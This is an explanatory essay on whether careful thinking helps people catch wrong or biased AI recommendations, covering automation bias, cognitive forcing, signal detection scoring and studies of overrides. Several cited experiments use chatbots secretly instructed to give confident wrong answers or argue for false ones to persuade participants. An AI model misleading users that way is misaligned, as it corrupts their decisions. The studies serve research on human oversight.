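# Whether careful thinking catches biased AI recommendations, and when people overrule systems that are wrong

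## What reviewing an AI recommendation involves and how overrides are scored

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with decisions about people usually leave the last step to a person. In a typical hiring case, an AI system scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter looks through some of the files and either accepts the shortlist or changes it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) studied this situation in an experiment reported in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. Their 260 participants chose candidates for two jobs with the help of scores that seemed to come from an algorithm, and they could edit any score and ask for changes to the final selection. A reviewer overrides the AI when their final decision differs from its recommendation, whether that recommendation was good or bad.

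Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation requires employers who select staff with AI to keep a human check unless applicants explicitly waive it, as Kupfer and colleagues explain in *Check the box!* (2023). The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, thinks that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

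Much depends, then, on what the recruiter does with the list. Does a reviewer who puts more effort into a case override the AI more often, and are the extra overrides made on recommendations that should be overridden? These questions are easy to confuse, but a yes to the first doesn't imply a yes to the second.

### Automation bias and the case for thinking harder

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological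 bias the Act names.

The idea is much older than current AI. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes 80 students who watched gauges and a map while keeping a simulated aircraft on target. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none. The aid gave no prompt for six other events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

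The aided students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain this result. Across all 100 events, the aided group responded correctly about 89 times and the unaided group about 84. Because an aid can improve overall performance even while causing automation bias, telling people to ignore the machine is poor advice. Automation bias also occurs with newer systems. A May 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians working with a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

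One common explanation is the dual-process account, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow reasoning. Intuition takes little effort, while reasoning takes time and attention, so people use it sparingly. A recruiter who sees a score of 87 beside an applicant's name has a first answer without any effort, and on this account will keep it unless something prompts slower reasoning. Making people think can lead them to correct the first answer, but people also use slow reasoning to find arguments for what they already believed.

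The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s to explain persuasion, is more exact about when people think. According to the model, people weigh the content of a message, which Petty and Cacioppo call "elaboration", only when they are both motivated and able to do so. Otherwise they go by surface cues, such as how expert the source seems. Ability includes having enough time, being free of distraction and knowing enough to judge. A recruiter with only an hour to review 200 files would therefore go by surface cues however keen she is, as would one who has all week but does not care about the post. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that the usual format of hiring tools, one summary score per applicant, encourages people to rely on such cues.

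The model also predicts that strong arguments should persuade people who elaborate and weak ones should not, a difference that "think harder" alone does not predict. People who rely on cues should react to both in much the same way. Applied to AI advice, this means elaboration should help reviewers accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. If it only makes them override more often, they are not judging the advice any better.

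### Measuring effort

Researchers cannot observe elaboration directly, so they use stand-ins. Review time is the most convenient because the software already records it, but it cannot separate thought from other causes of delay. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who got a plain recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who got only tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation, averaged 48.5 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Some of the extra time presumably went into operating the tools. Slow readers also take longer, as do people who already disagree with the advice.

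A finer measure is which information a person opens. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule in which the important readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. When the aid proposes a diagnosis, the experimenters can see whether the operator opened the readings needed to verify it. In earlier experiments of this kind, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, but a few had opened every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues think that some operators discount the contradicting evidence and that others look at it without taking it in, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing". The click log is the same in both cases as it is for someone who checked carefully.

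Researchers can also ask people how hard they tried. When Skitka did, the aided and unaided students reported equal effort, although the aided students missed far more of the unprompted events. Either the students could not judge their own vigilance or they had put their effort somewhere other than the gauges. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, raise a similar problem with ratings of trust. People have limited insight into their own states, and occasional ratings miss how trust changes during the task.

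Two further measures describe the person rather than the particular case. Need for cognition is a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The test measures performance rather than preference, though people also score higher if they are good with numbers or have seen the puzzles before. Neither score shows how much thought a recruiter gave to a particular file, since even one who loves hard thinking may have been tired when she read it.

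Effort is only one of the things that affect how well people oversee AI, so even a perfect measure of it would be incomplete. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, starts with whether overseers can detect the relevant cues, and its list of obstacles includes poor interfaces and gaps in training as well as lapses of attention and motivation. To find out whether effort helped, researchers have to look at the decisions.

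### Scoring the decisions

Scoring an override requires a known right answer, which is often unavailable outside the laboratory. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify the unbiased true outcome. For example, a recruiter who rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done in the job. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers and planting errors in the advice.

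Each decision then has one of four outcomes. The reviewer is correct to accept right advice or override wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and overriding right advice is called underreliance. This scoring assumes a yes/no decision, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With a ranking or a score, a reviewer can rightly reject the AI's answer but replace it with another bad one.

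Researchers use signal detection theory to turn the four outcomes into a measure of skill. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Suppose that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides it when that suspicion passes a certain level. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The result therefore depends on how much the reviewer's suspicion differs between the two groups and on how much suspicion the reviewer requires before overriding.

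The distance between the groups is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The level is the threshold, c, which researchers measure from the midpoint between the groups. The formulas, which Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out for any yes/no task, become the following for overrides:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice overridden) − z(share of right advice overridden)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice overridden) + z(share of right advice overridden)]

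The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong advice from right. A high c means the reviewer is reluctant to override, whether the advice is right or wrong.

In an invented example, three reviewers assess 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The quick reviewer overrides 8 of the right ones (10%) and 6 of the wrong ones (30%). The z-values of these rates are −1.28 and −0.52, so d′ is 0.76 and c is 0.90.

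| Reviewer | Overrides of right advice (of 80) | Overrides of wrong advice (of 20) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 78 |
| Slower | 16 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 73 |
| Better-informed | 8 | 12 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84 |

The slower reviewer catches nine errors to the quick one's six, yet makes fewer correct decisions overall. The two are about equally good at telling wrong advice from right, but the slower one is more willing to override. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one, most of the extra overrides reject good advice. An experimenter who counted only the errors caught would report that taking more time had helped. The better-informed reviewer has nearly the same threshold for overriding as the slower one and gets eleven more decisions right, entirely because of higher sensitivity.

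A reviewer who accepted everything without opening a file would score 80, ahead of both the quick reviewer and the slower one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in the same way, makes the general point that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt them when the person is more accurate.

Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they may not be. The slower reviewer prevents three more errors than the quick one but overrides eight more good recommendations. That is worthwhile if letting an error through is more than about 2.7 times as bad as overriding a good recommendation, as it is in some jobs. Even then, the benefit comes from the difference in harm between the two mistakes, because the slower reviewer is no better at telling wrong recommendations from good ones.

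Simpler scores do not separate sensitivity from threshold. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight the rate of agreement with the AI. In the example, the quick reviewer agrees with the AI 86% of the time, the better-informed one 80% and the slower one 75%, but these rates do not show who decides best. Accuracy is a better measure, but it still depends on both sensitivity and threshold. Wixted describes two people with the same d′ of 2.0 on a memory test, one scoring 84% correct and the other 74%, only because the second says yes too readily.

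Acceptance is also ambiguous because a recruiter who accepts a recommendation may have relied on it or reached the same view alone. To tell these apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the advice, then decide again. Experimenters can then distinguish people who dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one from people who were wrong from the start.

Signal detection also has weaknesses. An experiment that contains only wrong advice cannot yield a d′, because it cannot distinguish good judgment from rejecting everything. Shares of 0% and 100% have no z-value, so researchers usually adjust them as if half a case had gone the other way. When few recommendations are wrong, this adjustment can be badly misleading. It gives the reviewer who accepts all 100 recommendations a d′ of about 0.54, even though that reviewer shows no discernment. The sign and meaning of c also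 vary between papers. *Beyond AI advice* scores acceptance, so its c runs in the opposite direction. In Benk and Miller's experiment, a "hit" means finding a theme, so their c describes how readily people say a theme is present.

Everything above concerns wrong recommendations, meaning those that don't match a known right answer for the case. A biased recommendation favors or disfavors a group, and it may look sensible in any single case because the bias may show only across many cases. Langer and colleagues argue that the same scoring can be used for unfairness if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. That choice changes who counts as a good reviewer. Suppose 70% of a shortlist are men, and 70% of the equally qualified applicants were men. A recruiter who replaces some of the men with women corrects an error if the standard is equal numbers of men and women, but introduces one if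 the standard is equal selection rates.

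## The view that reviewers miss errors because they think too little

Checking a recommendation takes effort, while accepting it takes almost no effort. Suppose a recruiter has 200 scored applications and needs five minutes to check each score properly. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. If one score in twenty is wrong, she would find at most ten errors, or one for every 100 minutes of checking. It is easier to form a general opinion of the system, such as "it's usually fine", and apply it to every file.

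In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people over-rely on AI because they rarely assess recommendations one by one and instead follow a rule of thumb about when to trust it. Even an explanation can increase overreliance, because people may take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent without examining its content.

The habit can work well with an accurate system, but a general opinion of the system doesn't help reviewers identify the cases where it is wrong. The view also suggests why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

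The view requires that reviewers can catch the errors when they try. It predicts that overreliance will be lower when an interface makes reviewers think, when they have more reason to get the answer right, or when they enjoy thinking. Reviewers should also get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, not just more willing to override the system.

### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing means adding an interface step meant to make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps on a task that needs no training. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal from a list of about ten, and then to choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

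A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one instead. Anyone who looked carefully at the picture could see the missed ingredient.

Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with figures for how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version of this plain design also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs offered the same suggestions and figures in a different way:

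- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people looked at the meal for 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with only 8% for people using the plain designs. This is the best evidence in the experiment for the view that people think too little. The participants came from the same pool and saw the same pictures, so many of those who accepted the AI's mistake could presumably have found the right ingredient themselves.

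The forcing designs raised the figure from 8% to 27%, less than half the way back to 49%. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%. Wrong answers that the AI had not suggested stayed at about 27%, so the extra overrides mostly led to right answers. The benefit was smaller when Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole answer, including the replacement. Correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, and the fall in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, could have been due to chance.

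But across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised the total by almost five points. It rose by one, so people probably did about five points worse on the meals where the AI was right. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, but it suggests that some of the gain came from people overriding the AI more readily, whether it was right or wrong.

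It is also unclear how much extra thinking the designs caused. People rated the task as about equally difficult with forcing and without it (2.84 and 2.86 on a five-point scale). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, although answering first seems to demand much more thought than clicking a button. The wait design adds only time, and experiments that vary time alone test the effect of time more cleanly.

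Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones, but their average trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly between the two. The trade-off is clearer in the correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. But the causation could run the other way, since people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

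Forcing designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373) in which three such designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into people's decisions.

Results are also unclear for longer tasks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI had produced a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving written feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

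People accepted flawed drafts least often in the assumptions group and most often in the what-if group, and this difference was significant. Neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt, who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but without a clear difference from the group with no prompt, their results don't show that it reduced overreliance at all. The assumptions group was also the smallest, with 45 people compared to 60 in the group with no prompt. If more people dropped out of it, those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

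A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group with no prompt, which would mean the prompt made people less accurate. But the same analysis also shows people judging the flawed drafts more accurately than the sound ones, while the unadjusted figures show the opposite. One explanation is that the outcome is reversed in the analysis, in which case the adjusted result favours the prompt. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

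### Paying people to get it right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested motivation more directly. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, in which 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. The questions were seven puzzles from a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People typed in their own answers and were free to consult or ignore an AI assistant, ChatGPT running GPT-4o, on each question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short and confident rationale.

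In the first experiment, held in a laboratory with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. That is a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14, though Shaw and Nave's summary gives the loss as 15. These averages include the puzzles on which people with the chatbot never opened it, almost half of those they were given. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones, overruling the other 20.2%. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

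Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work, as with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They count following a faulty answer as surrender, and overruling and correcting it as offloading. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer on 73.2% of trials, corrected it on 19.7%, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer on 7.1%.

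The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles where it was available. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that people became less selective about which answers to follow. People in a hurry could still reject an answer, but they rarely had time to find a better one. In the pooled data, the share of faulty answers that people corrected fell to 6.2% under time pressure, while the share they replaced with another wrong answer rose to 13.8%.

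The third experiment, with 450 people, is the most favourable to the view that people miss errors because they think too little. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overruled 42.3% of the AI's faulty answers they consulted, compared to 20.0% in the control group. They also followed 92.2% of its correct answers, compared to 87.6% in the control group.

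The table shows d′ and c calculated from the average rates that Shaw and Nave report. All the rates cover only trials in which people consulted the chatbot.

| Group | Overrode faulty answers | Overrode correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
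| Third, control | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

With incentives and feedback, sensitivity was about four times as high as in the control group, while the threshold dropped only slightly. The extra overrides were therefore mainly of wrong answers, as the view predicts. The row for the 30-second limit could be misleading, because it may count people who ran out of time as having rejected a correct answer.

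Even so, people in the rewarded group followed most of the faulty answers they consulted. The harm from a faulty chatbot did not shrink either. Everyone in the third experiment attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 42.4% in the control group and 64.2% in the rewarded group. When the chatbot was faulty, accuracy was 30.7% in the control group and 45.5% in the rewarded group, or 12 and 19 points lower. With one unaided puzzle per person, the difference between these drops may be chance, but incentives and feedback seem to have improved people's own reasoning at least as much as their ability to resist the chatbot.

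The experiment also cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of learning, because the same people got both the money and the feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. People in their experiments discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation and 48% of the time when they did not.

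In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the rewarded group rejected more of the faulty answers. General distrust cannot explain this, because the group also followed more of the correct answers. But the faulty answers were always the tempting ones, so feedback, which recruiters rarely get, could have taught people that the obvious answer to these puzzles is usually wrong. They could then have spotted bad advice without any more effort.

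### Reading thought from answers

Saying that someone surrendered to an AI is a claim about their thinking. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a person who adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The experiments recorded whether people consulted the chatbot, what they answered and how confident they felt. These measures don't show whether people scrutinised the chatbot's answer or knew they were deferring.

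Some people counted as surrendering may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, which would have shown this. More than half of the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong, so this probably happened often.

In the first experiment, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 53% of them. If its presence made no difference to the other puzzles, accuracy on the consulted ones fell by about 27 points. People followed the faulty answer on 80% of the consulted puzzles. By this rough calculation, in about a third of the cases that look like surrender, people gave up a right answer they would otherwise have reached. In the other two thirds, they would probably have been wrong anyway. The harm is still serious, but much smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

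Following the chatbot was also reasonable. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people scored alone. Nobody had told the participants that the chatbot would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best choice when the system is more accurate than the person.

The choice of puzzles also matters because people can check their answers using only the information in the question. If the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 stated in the puzzle. Effort therefore has a good chance of exposing a wrong answer. A recruiter can't check a score of 87 this way, because the file she can reread doesn't contain the right score. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) raises a similar concern that the Cognitive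 Reflection Test's brainteasers, which lack context, may not capture how people reflect in messier decisions. Shaw and Nave's results show that motivated people can catch errors that thought alone can expose, but it remains unclear how many of a hiring system's errors are of that kind.

### People who like to think

If reviewers miss errors because they think too little, people who enjoy thinking should miss fewer. Shaw and Nave's pooled results fit this prediction. When the chatbot was wrong, a person one standard deviation higher in need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) had about half the odds of following its answer rather than correcting it.

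The results of each experiment alone are less clear. In the first, people high in need for cognition were more accurate when the chatbot was faulty, but they also consulted it less. In both experiments, once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely than others to follow it. They may therefore have been more accurate in the first experiment partly because they consulted the chatbot less. Hiring software usually shows the score whether or not the recruiter wants it, so any such benefit would disappear.

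Other traits better predicted whether people followed a faulty answer or corrected it. Shaw and Nave also gave people a two-minute reasoning test. People who scored one standard deviation higher had a little over a third of the odds of following a faulty answer rather than correcting it. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds. The reasoning test measures ability more than willingness, so its result fits the view that some people cannot find the error at least as well as it fits the view that they do not try.

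In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues split people at the median score for need for cognition, a measure of how much they enjoy thinking. With the plain designs, high scorers followed the AI's mistakes 77% of the time, compared to 50% for low scorers. The low scorers gained little from this because they made more mistakes of their own, and both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time. Enjoying thinking did not protect people from the AI's mistakes until the interface changed.

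Forcing helped the high scorers somewhat more. Their correct choices of ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, while the low scorers' rose from 9% to 26%. The difference was clearer for the whole answer, where only the high scorers improved significantly. They were also the only group that trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain ones. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, since it gives the most help to people who already do better at the task.

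Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion by an adviser. But the advisers in those experiments sometimes argued for the right answer, so resisting them was not always the better choice.

### Stakes and saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether advice is right can also say so. A recruiter, for example, might mark a file as uncertain and pass it to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (July 2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reported five experiments on this option with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model they used got them wrong almost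 every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the next three experiments, people in the stakes groups gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The penalty brought back few of the "I don't know" answers, though it should have brought back many if people had been accepting the AI's answers only because the answers had no consequences. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

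| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second: stakes explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Third: reminder at every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Fourth: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Money did change behaviour in other ways. In the second experiment, where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 for those without. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Accuracy also rose in the fourth experiment, from 7% to 14%, even though everyone saw the AI's answer. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing, but not less able, to withhold an answer, because people use more of their own judgment when they have a reason to.

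That conclusion overstates the role of motivation. In the second experiment, people given AI and financial stakes were right on 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, so they lost around six cents per question. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the incentives as modest, which they were in absolute terms, but six questions put up to 60 cents at risk, more than the base payment of £0.30 for taking part.

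The confidence ratings may explain why the money had so little effect. When no money was at stake, people were on average 30% confident in their answers without the AI and 76% confident with it. Someone who is 76% sure should answer even with a penalty for being wrong. People trusted the AI's answer too much, and they couldn't learn from a penalty alone that it was false. The rise in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because nearly all the advice was wrong and people could do better just by using the AI less.

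More effort could also do little to help, because nobody can work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have not seen. This does not explain all the errors, since people with neither AI nor stakes got 27.5% of the questions right, while people with AI got only 9.2% right. Some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. But most participants could not answer most of the questions, and they had nothing to check the AI's answers against.

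## The view that reviewers lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad

Another common view of why wrong advice gets through is that many reviewers know too little about the case to tell good advice from bad. On this view, they may be trying hard, but thinking longer doesn't help because they lack the relevant knowledge.

Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 87 and a file that holds only the facts the AI used to produce it. If nothing she knows differs, on average, between applicants with right scores and applicants with wrong ones, she can't on average be more suspicious of the wrong scores than of the right ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is zero however long she looks. She can still change her threshold by deciding to be more suspicious of every score. She would then catch more errors, but if most recommendations are right, most of her extra overrides would reject good advice, as the slower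 reviewer's did in the invented example.

On this view, careful thinking can still raise sensitivity, but only up to a limit set by the reviewer's information. That limit is high for the bat-and-ball puzzle, because the question contains everything needed to check an answer, but it may be low in hiring. It also matters whether the reviewer's information is independent of the AI's. A recruiter who phones a former manager may learn something that the score could not reflect, while one who rereads the CV is mostly repeating the AI's work. If this view is right, sensitivity should rise when reviewers know more about the case, and effort without that knowledge should mostly move the threshold.

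### Advice compared with a second opinion

One way to find out how well people judge advice is to compare their results with those of a procedure that doesn't require them to judge it. *Beyond AI advice* describes such a procedure. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. Both people need to know something about the case, but neither has to decide whether to trust the AI.

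The paper models the two approaches for yes/no decisions. Let h be the chance that a person working alone is right, and a the chance that the AI is right:

Accuracy with a second opinion = h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

Accuracy with advice = h·a + h·(1 − a)·(share of wrong advice rejected) + (1 − h)·a·(share of right advice accepted)

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The next covers cases where only the person is right at first, and the last covers cases where only the AI is. The model assumes that people and the AI make errors independently, that everyone is equally accurate, and that nobody changes their mind after the AI agrees with them, so the two shares apply only when the person and the AI disagree.

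The formulas differ only in who settles a disagreement. With a second opinion, a fresh person settles it and is right with probability h. With advice, the original person settles it and has to work out whether the AI is right. For advice to match a second opinion, someone with a neutral threshold, who is as good at rejecting wrong advice as at accepting right advice, must therefore also settle disagreements correctly with probability h. That requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.05 if people are right 70% of the time, 1.68 at 80% and 2.56 at 90%. The required d′ is lower for someone who leans towards the AI when the AI is more accurate than they are.

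The researchers applied this to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos, news headlines and rearrest. They simulated the second opinions by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The second-opinion procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The model correctly predicted which approach would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some with explained advice.

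The reason lies in the cases where the AI and the person disagreed, which were about a third of the total. Out of every 100 cases, there were 21 where they disagreed and the AI was right, and 13 where they disagreed and it was wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct out of 34 disagreements |
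|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the person's first answer stands | 0% | 100% | 13.0 |

When advice contradicted their own answer, people rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. The 80% figure therefore mostly reflects people sticking to their first answer rather than good judgment. The two rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, of about 0.43. By the same figures, people working alone were right about 69% of the time, so they would have needed a d′ of about 1 to match the second opinion.

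In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, people followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. The two results are compatible because the 80% figure includes only people who had reached the right answer on their own. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants had probably not reached any answer when they opened the chatbot.

The 47% in the table is better evidence for the knowledge view. These second people saw no advice, so automation bias cannot have misled them, but they did about as well as a coin flip on the cases the AI got wrong. Their errors were not independent of the AI's, contrary to the model's assumption. People and AI systems seem to find many of the same cases hard, so reviewers tend to lack knowledge on the cases where they most need it.

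Another result fits the view less well. In the five datasets where the researchers could sort people by their accuracy without AI, the stronger performers were also more accurate with advice, but the researchers found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in sensitivity or threshold. If knowing more about a task makes people better judges of advice, the strong performers should have had higher sensitivity. Perhaps they disagreed with the AI mainly on the hardest cases, where their extra skill helped least. If not, skill at a task is less closely tied to skill at judging advice about it than the view implies.

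### Judges who overrule a risk score

Professionals might have more to contribute than the people in these datasets, many of whom were paid online participants. Bail judges are a good test because they see the defendant in person and can consider facts an algorithm never receives. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what happened when judges departed from an algorithm's recommendation.

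Researchers can observe misconduct before trial only among the defendants a judge releases. If a judge detains someone against the algorithm's advice, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up to court. A judge who detains people at random could have as little misconduct on record as one who detains only dangerous people.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed quasi-experimental tools for this problem. Such methods usually rely on courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 60, and nine of them miss court or commit another offence. The lenient judge releases 90, and 21 of them do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one does, the 30 extra releases account for the 12 extra failures. This implies that about 40% of the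 30 comparable defendants the strict judge detained would have failed if released. With many judges, researchers can extend the trend to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone with a given risk score. They can then test whether the people for whom a judge overrides the recommendation really are riskier, or safer, than others with the same score.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. These judges had legal training and were deciding real cases, but their overrides seem to have had a sensitivity close to zero. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

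Angelova, Dobbie and Yang have only suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant private information (facts that the judge has and the algorithm lacks) and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. The knowledge view predicts the first difference. The second is harder for it to explain, because a judge who gives too much weight to a shocking detail has information that the algorithm may lack, and it makes her decisions worse. Slower thinking might help her, unless she spent the extra time dwelling on the same detail.

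### Experience as partial protection

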